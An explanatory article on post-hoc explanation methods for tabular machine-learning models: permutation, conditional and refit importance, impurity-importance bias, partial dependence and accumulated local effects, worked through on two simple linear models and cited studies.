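# Post-hoc explanation of tabular machine-learning models: what feature importance, partial dependence and Shapley values can and cannot tell you

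## The trained model, the table and the questions asked of them

Post-hoc explanation methods show how a trained machine-learning model uses its inputs. Analysts often apply them to tabular models, which predict one column of a table from the others, such as whether a borrower will default, how many bicycles a city will rent out on a given day, or whether a patient with pneumonia will survive. Such a model can predict well even when nobody, including its makers, knows what relationship between the columns it has learned. The methods produce a ranking of columns, a curve, or a breakdown of one prediction into parts. Each of these has an exact, usually short definition, and much of the misinterpretation comes from readers taking the result as the answer to a different question.

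### Rows, columns and the learned function

Each row of the table is one case, such as a patient, a loan or a day. Each column, also called a feature, records one fact about every case, such as age or income. The column to predict is the target. Training uses rows with a known target to find a rule that predicts the target well from the other columns. This rule is the learned function f, which takes a row x and returns a prediction f(x).

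We score f by its mean squared error, the average over rows of the squared difference between the true target and the prediction. This error has to be computed on held-out rows, which were not used in training, because a flexible model can more or less memorise its training rows.

Which rows to hold out depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study of 142 tables, gives the example of two people with the same table of transactions. One wants to find past fraud for investigators to follow up, and can hold out rows at random. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens, so must train on earlier transactions and test on later ones, because a random split would make the model look more accurate than it is. Similarly, if a model will be used at hospitals that aren't in its data, whole hospitals must be held out of training. A low held-out error is evidence that the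 model predicts well on rows like the held-out ones, but only weak evidence about other rows.

The usual kinds of model differ in how they build f. A linear model multiplies each column by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A decision tree sends a row through a series of yes-or-no tests (is income above 30,000?) to a final value. A random forest averages many such trees, each grown on a random sample of the rows. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. A neural network passes the row through layers of weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions in between.

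Tabular foundation models are newer and work differently. *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) describes Google's version, a network that is trained once, on hundreds of millions of synthetic tables, and whose weights then stay fixed. Given a new table, the network takes the training rows and the rows to predict as a single input, much as a chatbot takes a prompt with examples in it, and produces the predictions in one pass. The learned function f for that table is therefore the network plus the training rows in its input, so replacing those rows changes f even though the weights stay the same.

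Boosted trees were the default choice for years. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 tables and found that boosted trees were still strong, neural networks had caught up given enough computing time, and foundation models did best on the smaller tables. A year later Prior Labs, the company behind one of those foundation models, reported in *TabPFN-3* (2026) beating boosted trees tuned for eight hours, on tables of up to a million rows and 200 columns. In *Beyond IID*, which tested an earlier TabPFN, trees and conventional neural networks were still ahead on large tables and on tables split by group. *TabBioMed* (2026) ranked 21 models on 94 biomedical tables. Foundation models reached the top five on 88 of them, but even the leading model's average rank was about eighth. Someone who has to explain a model may therefore encounter any of these kinds,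 which is a practical reason to want methods that work on all of them.

### Reading a model and probing one

Some models need no probing because their form is simple enough to read. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, work through a case with Portuguese school records, where grades run from 0 to 20. A linear model predicts a pupil's mathematics grade as 10.46 plus 0.77 times the number of points by which the pupil's Portuguese grade exceeds the average. Anyone can read that: one more point in Portuguese goes with about three quarters of a point in mathematics. A three-layer neural network using all the available columns cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, which takes the typical miss from four grade points to about three. But nobody can read the network's weights one by one. A large weight may push the prediction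 up, push it down or do nothing, depending on all the others. (The comparison makes the network's form look better than it should, since the linear model had only one column to work with.)

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or fits what people already know about the subject. For tables, the constraint is often sparsity, meaning few columns or few rules, because a person can hold only a handful of items in mind at once. It is doubtful whether a linear model with hundreds of columns counts as interpretable, since a person can read each coefficient but can't take them all in together.

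A post-hoc explanation leaves the model as it is and computes a summary of f after training. Some of these summaries depend on a particular kind of model, like the importance scores that random forests derive from the splits in their trees. The rest are model-agnostic, which means they need only the ability to feed in rows and collect predictions. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes all the model-agnostic methods as sampling rows, altering them, getting the model's predictions for the altered rows, and aggregating the results. The methods differ in what they alter and what they aggregate, and those two choices determine what the result means.

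The line between readable and opaque models is blurry. Logistic regression is considered readable, but its coefficients are in log odds, so an analyst who wants effects on probabilities has to compute them afterwards. A boosted-tree model, though considered opaque, becomes a sum of one-column curves that can be plotted and read if every tree is limited to a single split.

Reading a model directly removes doubt only about f. *Methods Overview* points out that treating a readable model as a description of the data requires assuming that its structure matches how the data came about. That assumption is harder to defend when an unreadable model predicts the same target better.

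### Three things a claim can be about

*Goals of Interpretability*, another chapter of Molnar's book, retells the case of a well-known hospital model that predicted pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was correct as a description of the model, in which an entry of "asthma" lowered the predicted risk, and of the patient records, in which the asthma patients had done better. It was badly wrong as a statement about asthma, which is a risk factor. Those patients had done better because doctors treated them earlier and more aggressively with antibiotics, and the table had no column for that treatment.

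The statement "asthma lowers the risk" can be a claim about the learned function, associations in the data or effects in the world. Here it was true of the function and the data, but false as a claim about asthma's effect.

Claims about the learned function concern f alone. Under the strict definition in *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026), f ignores a column if changing that column never changes the prediction, whatever values the other columns hold. This definition does not depend on the data. It covers even rows that could never occur, such as a two-year-old with a mortgage, because f returns a prediction for those too.

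*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of association between a column and the target. A column has an unconditional association with the target if knowing it alone helps to predict the target. It has a conditional association if it still helps once the other columns are known. A column can have either kind without the other. If two fair coins are tossed and the target is 1 when they differ, neither coin helps to predict the target alone, but together they predict it perfectly. A noisy copy of a useful column is informative alone but adds nothing once the original is known. A doctor with a panel of blood markers may want to know both which markers go with the disease, which is a question about unconditional association, and which ones the laboratory could stop measuring, which is a question about conditional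 association.

Raskutti and colleagues add a version based on error, which measures how much the error of the best possible model of a given kind increases without the column. The result depends on both the data and the kind of model allowed. A column whose relationship to the outcome is entirely curved may not improve linear models at all.

A column has an effect on the target in the world if forcing it to a different value, by treatment, policy or experiment, would change the target. Freiesleben and colleagues state that models trained to predict a target from observed rows represent associations, and that inferring causes from them requires further assumptions or data from interventions. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that the gap between association and causation would remain even with perfect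 predictions and a perfectly accurate explanation of the model.

Which kind of claim matters depends on who is asking. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast a loan applicant with a cancer biologist. The applicant wants to know what the bank's model did with the application, and has no interest in a column the model ignores, however informative it is. The biologist is not concerned with any particular model and wants a list of genes worth testing, including any that a model ignored because it used a close substitute. Freiesleben and colleagues draw a similar line between an auditor, who distrusts the model and checks it against a standard, and a scientist, who hopes to learn from it. They want the scientist to audit the model before trying to learn from it.

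### The questions people ask

Most requests for an explanation are versions of one of six questions. For each one, the table gives the method people usually use and the kind of claim its result can support.

| Question | Usual method | What it does | What the answer is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model use this column? | Individual curves | Varies the column in one row, holds the rest fixed and records the prediction | The learned function |
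| How much does accuracy depend on it? | Permutation importance | Shuffles the column among the rows and measures the rise in error | The learned function, scored against the data |
| | Refit importance | Drops the column, trains again and measures the rise in error | Associations, as far as this kind of model can pick them up |
| What shape is the relationship? | Partial dependence, accumulated local effects | Traces the average prediction, or adds up small local changes in it, as the column varies | The learned function; associations only under further conditions |
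| Why this prediction? | Shapley values (often through the software SHAP) | Divides the gap between this prediction and the average one among the columns | The learned function or the associations, depending on the version |
| What would change the prediction? | Counterfactual explanation | Searches for a similar row with a different prediction | The learned function |
| Does the column cause the outcome? | None of the above alone; an experiment or a causal model | Intervenes on the column, or assumes enough about causes to work out what an intervention would do | Effects in the world |

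The list omits "Which column matters most?" because that question is too vague to have one answer. Ewald and colleagues show this on a small public table of bicycle rentals, with 731 days and 12 columns. They train one random forest, which explains 90% of the variance on test data, and compute both permutation importance and refit importance. The two methods agree on several of the top six columns (temperature, season, humidity, days since the records began) but rank them differently, even though both are computed correctly. An analyst who ran only one of them would not see that the ranking depends on the method.

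In practice, people seem to choose explanation methods for weak reasons. Ewald and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which practitioners from industry and science had to choose between methods and justify their choice. They mostly relied on factors such as the year of publication or whether the output agreed with what they already believed.

### Two models of one small table

It is hard to judge an explanation of a model that nobody understands, so it helps to have a case where everything is known in advance. Take a table with two columns, X1 and X2. Both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and their correlation is 0.9, so a row with a high X1 nearly always has a high X2. The target is

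Y = X1 + noise,

where the noise has variance 1 and is independent of both columns. The variance of Y is then 2, half from X1 and half from the noise.

Two models predict Y from this table:

| | Prediction | Mean squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | x1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Model B | 0.5 x1 + 0.5 x2 | 1.05 | 47.5% |

Model A's error is the noise alone, which has variance 1, and no model can do better on these columns. Model B's error is the noise plus half the difference between X1 and X2. That half-difference has variance 0.25 × (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9) = 0.05, so Model B's total error variance is 1.05. The proportion of variance explained is 1 − (error variance / 2).

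The two models make similar predictions on an ordinary row. With x1 = 1.2 and x2 = 1.0, model A predicts 1.2 and model B predicts 1.1. Their errors are so close that the worse model would have the lower error in roughly one in seven tests on 100 held-out rows. This matters because two models that predict equally well can still need different explanations.

Both models are linear so that anyone can read them. If a method returns a surprising number for A or B, hidden complexity in f cannot be the cause.

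The three kinds of claim already differ in this example. Model A ignores X2, and model B gives it the same weight as X1. In the data, X2 has a correlation of 0.64 with Y, not far below the 0.71 of X1, but it adds no information about Y once X1 is known. If the equation above describes how Y actually arises, forcing X1 up by one unit raises Y by one on average, and forcing X2 up while holding X1 fixed does not change Y.

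No amount of data from this table could establish that last part. Suppose instead that Y is generated first, with variance 2, that X1 is half of Y plus noise of variance 0.5, and that X2 is 0.9 times X1 plus noise of variance 0.19. The resulting table has the same joint distribution, so models A and B have the same errors on it. But X1 is now a consequence of Y, and raising X1 would not change Y.

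## Measuring how much a model relies on a column

An importance score measures how much worse predictions become when the information in a column is removed. It is the prediction error without that information minus the error with the column intact. There are several ways to remove the information, and they give quite different scores on models A and B.

### Shuffling the column

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001, together with random forests. For each tree, Breiman took the rows left out of its training sample, ran them through the tree, shuffled one column among them and ran them through again. The score was the average loss of accuracy over all the trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the inputs to the whole model instead of to each tree, so their version works for any model. They call the result model reliance.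 The procedure is short:

1. Compute the model's error on a set of rows with known targets.
2. Shuffle one column's values among those rows, leaving the other columns and the target in place.
3. Get predictions for the altered rows and compute the error again.
4. Subtract the original error from the new one. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average.

As a formula, the score is

E[L(Y, f(X*, Z))] − E[L(Y, f(X, Z))],

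where X is the column under study, Z stands for all the other columns, L is the loss (here the squared error), E is the average over rows, and X* is a value of the column taken from a random row. The model stays the same throughout, so the score answers a question about one trained model: how much of its accuracy depends on having the right values in this column?

When x1 is shuffled, model A predicts each row's target from another row's x1. The error then has three independent parts (the row's own value, the other row's value and the noise), each with variance 1. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 3, so the importance of x1 is 2. Shuffling x2 does not change the error, because A does not use it.

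The score of 2 equals the target's whole variance, even though half of that variance is noise, because shuffling the column makes A worse than no model at all. Predicting the average for every row would give an error of 2, whereas A still produces high and low predictions that are now unrelated to the row. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) derives a general rule: if the true relationship is a sum of separate contributions from the columns, and the model has learned it exactly, a column's permutation importance is twice the variance of its contribution. The score therefore should not be read as a share of the variance explained.

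In model B, shuffling x1 raises the error from 1.05 to 1.60 and shuffling x2 raises it to 1.50, so their scores are 0.55 and 0.45. The scores differ even though both columns have a weight of 0.5. For a linear model and squared error, the rise is twice the column's weight times the covariance between the column and what is left of the target after subtracting the other terms of the prediction. That covariance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 for x1 and 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for x2.

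Researchers have criticised the scores of correlated columns as both too high and too low. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that shuffling gives such columns higher scores, while *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) warns that an important column can get a small score if close substitutes for it remain in the table. Model B shows both effects. Its x2 scores 0.45 despite adding nothing to x1, and its x1 scores only 0.55, compared with 2 in model A. Both scores correctly measure how much accuracy B would lose if someone shuffled that column. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* concludes that whether the higher scores count as a bias depends on the application. In genetics they can be useful, because correlated markers may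 help to locate the variant that matters.

Shuffling also creates rows that pair high values of x1 with low values of x2. Such rows almost never occur in the data, and a model more complex than B could make erratic predictions on them.

### Dropping the column and training again

Refit importance, which the literature usually calls leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, deletes the column from the table and runs the training procedure again. The score is

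E[L(Y, g(Z))] − E[L(Y, f(X, Z))],

where g is the new model, trained on the other columns only. Suppose the training procedure finds the best linear model, which on the full table is model A. Without x1, the best available prediction is 0.9 × x2. That misses the part of X1 that X2 does not determine, which has variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the error rises from 1.00 to 1.19. Without x2, the procedure produces model A again and the rise is 0.

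So scrambling x1 raises the error by 2, but removing it and retraining raises the error by only 0.19, because the retrained model can put its weight on x2 instead. The smaller number is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to keep paying for a measurement. Fisher and colleagues call it algorithm reliance because it compares two models rather than describing one. If an analyst started from model B's error of 1.05 and refitted without x2, the score would be 1.00 − 1.05 = −0.05. The score is negative because B's weights were poorly chosen and retraining corrects them.

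### Replacing the column with plausible values

Conditional importance keeps the model fixed and uses the same formula as permutation importance, except that X* comes from the distribution of the column given the rest of the row. Strobl and colleagues developed a version for random forests in 2008. An analyst can approximate it by shuffling the column only among rows that are similar in the other columns, or by training a second model to predict the column and drawing values from that model.

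For x1 in model B, the replacement is 0.9 × x2 plus fresh random variation with variance 0.19, which raises the error by 0.19 to 1.24. For x2, the replacement is 0.9 × x1 plus fresh variation, and the error stays at exactly 1.05. This gives x2 a score of zero, even though it supplies half the weight in every prediction. The score is zero because x2 is useful to B only as a rough copy of x1, and a newly drawn rough copy is just as useful.

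(The match with the refit score of 0.19 is a coincidence, due to B's weight of one half. In model A, where x1 has a weight of 1, its conditional importance is 0.38.)

| Score | x1 | x2 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, model A | 2.00 | 0 | How much accuracy does this model lose if the column's values are scrambled? |
| Permutation, model B | 0.55 | 0.45 | |
| Conditional, model A | 0.38 | 0 | How much accuracy does this model get from information that only this column carries? |
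| Conditional, model B | 0.19 | 0 | |
| Refit, best linear model | 0.19 | 0 | How much accuracy do we lose if we stop collecting the column and retrain? |

Suppose x1 and x2 are readings from two sensors and model B is running in a factory. An engineer worried that the second sensor might start sending bad readings should look at the 0.45. If a manager is deciding whether to buy that sensor again next year and there is time to retrain the model, the refit score of 0 is the relevant one.

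Suppose the law forbids the model to use column x2. Model B would pass a test based on either the conditional or the refit score, even though x2 has half the weight in each of its predictions. A zero on either score is therefore no evidence that a model ignores a column. This matters in cases like the one Fisher and colleagues study, where the worry is that a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending depends on race or sex.

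### Loss, rows, shuffles and groups

All of these scores depend on the loss. In the earlier example with two fair coins, the target is 1 if the coins differ, and the model predicts it perfectly. Shuffling one coin makes half the predictions wrong, so the coin's importance is 0.5 if the loss is the share of wrong predictions. Another common loss, cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With cross-entropy, the importance is infinite, as Ewald and colleagues point out, because the model gave half the outcomes a probability of zero.

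Fisher and colleagues mostly divide the two errors instead of subtracting them, so a value of 1 means no reliance. Model A then scores 3 for x1, and model B scores 1.52 and 1.43. The ratio can fall below 1 if a model has the direction of a relationship wrong, because scrambling the column then improves the predictions.

One can also leave the target out and measure only how far the predictions move. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, do this for databases of several linked tables by averaging the absolute change in the prediction. With this measure, shuffling x1 or x2 in model B gives the same score, 0.56, because the two columns have the same weight and spread. This is closer to what people usually mean by a model "using" a column, but a high score doesn't show that the column improves the predictions.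 In the study's experiments, this score often agreed with scores built from averaged Shapley values, which take much more computation. Across all the methods tested, rankings agreed well when the target was a number and considerably less when it was a category.

It is safer to compute importance on held-out rows. On training rows, a model can appear to depend on noise columns that only helped it memorise the targets, and Ewald and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration of this. Fisher and colleagues prove that training rows are good enough if there are many of them and the class of possible models is sufficiently restricted, but this gives little assurance for a large neural network trained on a few thousand rows.

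A single shuffle gives a somewhat random result. Fisher and colleagues avoid this by combining every row with every other row's value of the column, which takes 9,900 predictions for 100 rows. For larger tables, they suggest splitting the rows into two halves and swapping the column between them. The Python library scikit-learn averages five shuffles by default. Averaging more shuffles does not make up for a held-out set that is too small.

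Columns that carry overlapping information are often best scored as a group. Shuffling x1 and x2 together, so that each row receives both values from the same other row, raises model B's error by 1.90, nearly twice the sum of the two separate scores. Dropping both columns and refitting raises the error by 1.00, whereas the separate refit scores add up to 0.19. If a useful column appears twice, each copy has a refit importance of zero, and only the group score shows that the information matters.

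### Why the built-in score of a forest can rank noise highly

Software for random forests and boosted trees usually offers another score, impurity importance, which takes almost no computation beyond training. To make a split, the algorithm searches for the column and the cut that most reduce impurity within the groups it creates. Impurity means the variance of the target within a group or, if the target is a category, how mixed the categories are (often measured by the Gini index). A column's importance is the sum of the reductions from all the splits that use it.

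The score comes from the same training rows on which the algorithm searched for the best cut. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) explains that a column with more possible cuts has more chances to produce a large reduction by luck. There is one way to divide two unordered categories into two groups, but there are seven ways to divide four and 524,287 ways to divide twenty.

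In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated 1,000 tables of 120 rows, with a yes-or-no target and five columns unrelated to it. One column was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Impurity importance should have been equal for all five, but it strongly favoured the continuous column and those with many categories. They then made the two-category column informative, with a 30% chance of a "yes" in one category and 70% in the other, but impurity importance still failed to identify it.

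Permutation importance did better in the same simulations. Its values for the noise columns averaged close to zero, but they varied more from run to run for columns with many categories. It ranked the informative column first in 93% of runs with the 30/70 split but only 19% with the 45/55 split, which is no better than choosing one of the five columns at random. Strobl and colleagues advise repeating the calculation with several random seeds before interpreting the results.

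The problem is still easy to reproduce nearly two decades later. In *Random forest variable importance in R*, Loess (2026) trained a forest to predict the energy use per square foot of 2,583 large buildings in Chicago, using five real columns and four columns of random values. A random column with 50 categories came second by impurity importance, ahead of the buildings' location, age and floor area. By permutation importance it came eighth of nine, and the five real columns took the first five places. Repeating the experiment with eight seeds put the 50-category column second by impurity every time, so a ranking can be stable and still contain this error. Adding a few columns of random values is an easy way to check whether the error affects a particular forest.

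The number of possible cuts explains the bias better than the number of distinct values, to which Loess attributes it. If the number of distinct values were the whole explanation, a continuous noise column with 2,583 of them should have ranked higher than seventh. An ordered column with that many values has only 2,582 possible cuts, while one with fifty unordered categories has more than 500 trillion.

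One remedy, recommended by Strobl and colleagues, is a forest that uses a statistical test to choose the column for each split before looking for the cut, and trains each tree on a subsample drawn without replacement. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, correct the impurity score itself with almost no extra computation. For tables that mix continuous and categorical columns, *Just add noise* (2026) proposes adding a little random noise to each categorical column to give it as many candidate cuts as a continuous one. Adding noise generally left predictive accuracy unchanged or improved it.

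### What a zero or non-zero score shows about the data

The scores so far describe models and training procedures, but many analysts also want to conclude whether a column is associated with the target in the data. Ewald and colleagues work out when each score supports such a conclusion. In the table, "ideal model" means the best possible model for the given loss. The row on training with one column alone refers to the reverse of refit importance. It compares the error of a model trained on only that column with the error of predicting a constant.

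| Score | If not zero | If zero |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Associated with the target on its own, if the column is independent of the others among rows with the same target | Not associated on its own, if the column is also independent of the others overall and the model is ideal under cross-entropy |
| One column alone | Associated on its own, if the model is ideal under squared error or cross-entropy | Not associated on its own, if the model is ideal under cross-entropy |
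| Conditional | Associated given the other columns, for any model | Not associated given the others, if the model is ideal under cross-entropy |
| Refit | Associated given the others, if both models are ideal under squared error or cross-entropy | Not associated given the others, if both models are ideal under cross-entropy |

Permutation importance can be misleading when columns are dependent, as they usually are in real tables. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, the target is pure noise and column x2 is an exact copy of column x1. The model predicts x1 − x2, which is always 0, the best possible prediction. Shuffling x1 stops the two columns from cancelling and raises the error from 1 to 3, so x1 gets an importance of 2 even though it is unrelated to the target.

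They found a similar problem with a linear model trained on 7,000 simulated rows. Two nearly identical columns were unrelated to the target, but the model included them as 0.36 x1 − 0.36 x2. Permutation importance marked both as relevant, and the model's accuracy didn't reveal the problem because it explained more than 99% of the variance on test rows. Permutation importance also missed a column that was associated with the target, presumably because the model relied on a noisy copy of it instead. Similarly, x2 in Model A scores zero despite a correlation of 0.64 with Y. Training on x2 alone would reveal the association by cutting the error from 2 to 1.19.

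A non-zero conditional importance is the strongest result in the table because it requires no assumptions about the model. If a column has no association with the target given the other columns, replacing its values with plausible ones produces rows that are statistically indistinguishable from real rows, so no model's error can change on average. This holds only if the replacement values follow the distribution of the column given the others, which the analyst has to estimate.

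The table's conclusions about zero scores require cross-entropy because the ideal model under squared error predicts only the target's average given the columns. If a column determines how widely the target varies but not its average, that model ignores the column, and every score in the table is zero for it even though it carries information about the target.

Importance scores can be far off when the models are not ideal. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) simulated tables for which they could calculate the true importances. In some of them, the target depended only on products of pairs of columns, so any one column alone was useless and its true score was zero. Boosted trees trained on single columns nevertheless gave scores whose absolute values totalled between 1.7 and 6.5 times the target's variance. The trees used the settings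 chosen for the full table, which probably made them overfit.

The same caution applies to the bicycle rentals. Ewald and colleagues conclude from the refit scores that the highest-ranked columns are associated with rentals given all the others. They also conclude that the columns at the top of the permutation ranking may merely share information with other columns. The first conclusion assumes that a random forest with default settings is close to ideal. The forest's high accuracy makes this plausible, but nobody can check it directly.

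Estimated scores are also almost never exactly zero, so the table is only useful with some measure of uncertainty. Repeating the shuffles and resampling the held-out rows shows how uncertain the score is for one fixed model. Measuring how much the score depends on the training rows requires retraining on different samples. Ewald and colleagues also describe shuffling the target, retraining and computing the importances many times, which shows how large a score can get when no column is related to the target. With dozens of columns, some will pass any such test by chance unless the analyst corrects for the number of tests.

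### Tabular foundation models change the costs

For most kinds of model, training is slow and prediction is fast, so permutation importance is faster to compute than refit importance. A tabular foundation model takes the training rows as part of its input, so refit importance needs no retraining. The analyst deletes the column from both the training rows and the rows to predict, then runs the network again. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) adapted refit importance and a retraining-based form of Shapley values to an early model of this kind.

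Permutation importance is slow when a model's predictions are slow. In Molnar's *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* (2026), it took 104 seconds on a laptop for the foundation model TabICL, with a table of only 1,000 rows. With five columns and five shuffles of each, the method has to predict the test rows 26 times. Refit importance took about as long as permutation importance for TabICL. For a random forest, refit importance took ten times as long as permutation importance, though the forest was much faster overall.

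*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains the slowness. A TabPFN-style model relates the training rows to one another and then relates each new row to all of them, so with N training rows and M rows to predict, the computation grows in proportion to N × (N + M). Every call repeats the N² part, so sending all the shuffled copies of the test rows in one large batch takes less computation than calling the model once per shuffle, which software written for other models tends to do.

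Caching, which stores the network's processed version of the training rows, also avoids the repetition. Prior Labs report that a cache makes TabPFN-3's predictions between ten and a thousand times faster. Shapley values, which require predictions for many altered versions of each row, become up to 120 times faster to compute, taking 1.08 seconds per explained row for a table of 200,000 rows and 500 columns.

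Caching, however, favours shuffling a column over dropping it. Permutation importance leaves the training rows unchanged, so one cache serves every column. Dropping a column changes the training rows and requires a new cache, which takes about 107 seconds for a million rows on a data-centre graphics processor. For 100 columns this takes about three hours, and TabPFN-3 averages eight such runs by default.

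Yasenov and Adams-Cohen found that refit importance from TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 was on average closer to the truth than refit importance from boosted trees. On the tables with products of columns, the scores' rank correlation with the true importances was 0.73 to 0.75 for the foundation models and 0.65 to 0.71 for the trees. The trees were better at identifying which columns mattered in one of the hardest settings, with 1,000 rows, 50 columns and correlations of 0.9 within pairs. They might have done better in other settings too if they had been retuned after each column was dropped. Because prediction required so much computation, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen halved the number of runs that TabPFN-3 averages and computed Shapley-based importance only for tables with ten columns.

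## Plotting how predictions change with a column

An importance score is a single number, so it can't show whether predictions rise or fall with a column, or where the relationship bends or levels off. Analysts plot curves to see this. Because f depends on all the columns, ten more years of age may raise one patient's predicted risk a lot and another's hardly at all, and a single curve for age averages over such differences. Methods for drawing the curve differ in which rows they average over, and in whether they average predictions or changes in predictions.

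### Individual curves and partial dependence

Take four rows with correlated columns, and model B, which predicts 0.5 x1 + 0.5 x2. To see how its predictions change with x2, we set x2 to −2, 0 and 2 in every row and leave x1 as it was:

| Row | x1 | Actual x2 | Prediction with x2 = −2 | With x2 = 0 | With x2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
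| 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | | | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The three predictions for any one row form an individual curve. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced plots of these curves under the name individual conditional expectation, or ICE. The averages in the bottom line form the partial dependence curve, which is older. Friedman proposed it in 2001, in a paper on boosted trees. As a formula, it is

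PD(v) = E[f(v, Z)],

where v is the value given to the column and Z stands for all the other columns. In practice the expectation is the average over the rows of the table. Every row counts equally at every v, whether or not v is a plausible value for that row. In the example, the curve rises by 2 as x2 goes from −2 to 2, so its slope is 0.5, which is the weight of x2 in the model.

### Accumulated local effects

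Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a curve that moves each row only a short distance. The procedure for accumulated local effects (ALE) has four steps:

1. Divide the column's range into bins.
2. For each row in a bin, get the prediction with the column at the bin's upper edge and at its lower edge, and subtract.
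3. Average these differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its average over the rows is zero.

With one bin from −2 to 0 and another from 0 to 2, rows 1 and 2 belong to the lower bin. Their differences are −1.0 − (−2.0) = 1 and −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1. Rows 3 and 4, in the upper bin, also give 1 each. Adding up the average difference in each bin gives heights of 0, 1 and 2, which become −1, 0 and 1 after centring, the same as partial dependence. But ALE never used the top right prediction in the table, where row 1 has an x1 of −2 and an x2 of 2. Such a row would hardly ever occur in data with a correlation of 0.9.

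If f is smooth and the bins become very narrow, the sum becomes an integral:

ALE(v) = ∫ E[f′(u, Z) | X = u] du − constant,

where f′ is the slope of f in the column X, and u runs from the column's lowest value up to v. Taking slopes only to add them up again looks pointless. It helps because, as *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) explains, taking the slope removes whatever the other columns contribute separately, and adding up then recovers the column's own contribution.

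ALE is also faster to compute. With n rows and K points on the curve, partial dependence needs K × n predictions, while ALE needs 2 × n, however many bins there are. Apley and Zhu used both on a neural network trained on 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington. With K = 100, a partial dependence curve took about five seconds on a laptop and an ALE curve took less than one. A plot of two columns at once took eight minutes with partial dependence and less than a second with ALE. The difference in speed matters more for tabular foundation models, which are slow to make predictions.

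### Why not simply average the predictions?

An even simpler curve alters no rows. It plots the average prediction among the rows that already have the value v, or E[f(X, Z) | X = v]. In the four rows above, the two with low x2 have an average x2 of −1.5 and an average prediction of −1.5. For the other two, both averages are 1.5. The slope is therefore 1, twice the weight that x2 has in the model, because rows with a higher x2 also tend to have a higher x1, and the curve for x2 includes the effect of both.

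On the full table, where the correlation is 0.9, the slopes are:

| | Partial dependence and ALE | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, x1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model A, x2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Model B, x1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Model B, x2 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Model A does not use x2, but rows where x2 is 1 have an average x1 of 0.9, so their average prediction is 0.9. The plain average therefore rises with x2. In 2001, Friedman warned against this curve.

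The slope of 0.9 correctly describes the data, since the target rises by 0.9 on average for each unit of x2. But an analyst can learn this without a model by averaging the target itself.

Partial dependence gives the right slopes here despite the strong correlation. If f is additive, meaning a sum of separate contributions from the columns, partial dependence and ALE both recover each contribution up to a constant, however correlated the columns are. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) is therefore too broad when it advises against using partial dependence for highly correlated columns because it assumes that columns are independent. As with shuffling, the danger is in what a more flexible model predicts for the implausible rows.

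### Averages that hide interactions

Two columns interact in f if the effect of changing one of them depends on the value of the other. For example, if f = x1 · x2 and the columns are independent and centred on zero, raising x1 by one unit changes the prediction by +2 in a row where x2 is 2 and by −1 in a row where x2 is −1. Each row's individual curve for x1 has a slope equal to x2. These slopes average to zero, so the partial dependence curve for x1 is flat. The curve for x2 is flat for the same reason, and so are both ALE curves.

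Yet the predictions depend only on these two columns. If both have variance 1 and the target is exactly x1 · x2, shuffling x1 raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, twice the variance of the target. Someone seeing that importance score next to a flat curve might well suspect a bug.

According to Friedman, partial dependence completely describes a column's role if f is a sum or product of one part that contains the column and another that doesn't. Here f is the product of x1 and x2, so it meets this condition, but the curve for x1 is flat because it equals x1 times the average of x2, which is zero. If x2 averaged 3, the curve would be a line with slope 3.

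Goldstein and colleagues show the same problem in a trained model. They generated 1,000 rows and trained boosted trees on them. In this data, the target rises by 5 per unit of x2 when a third column is positive and falls by 5 per unit when it is negative. The partial dependence curve for x2 was nearly flat, even though the individual curves formed a large X, half rising and half falling.

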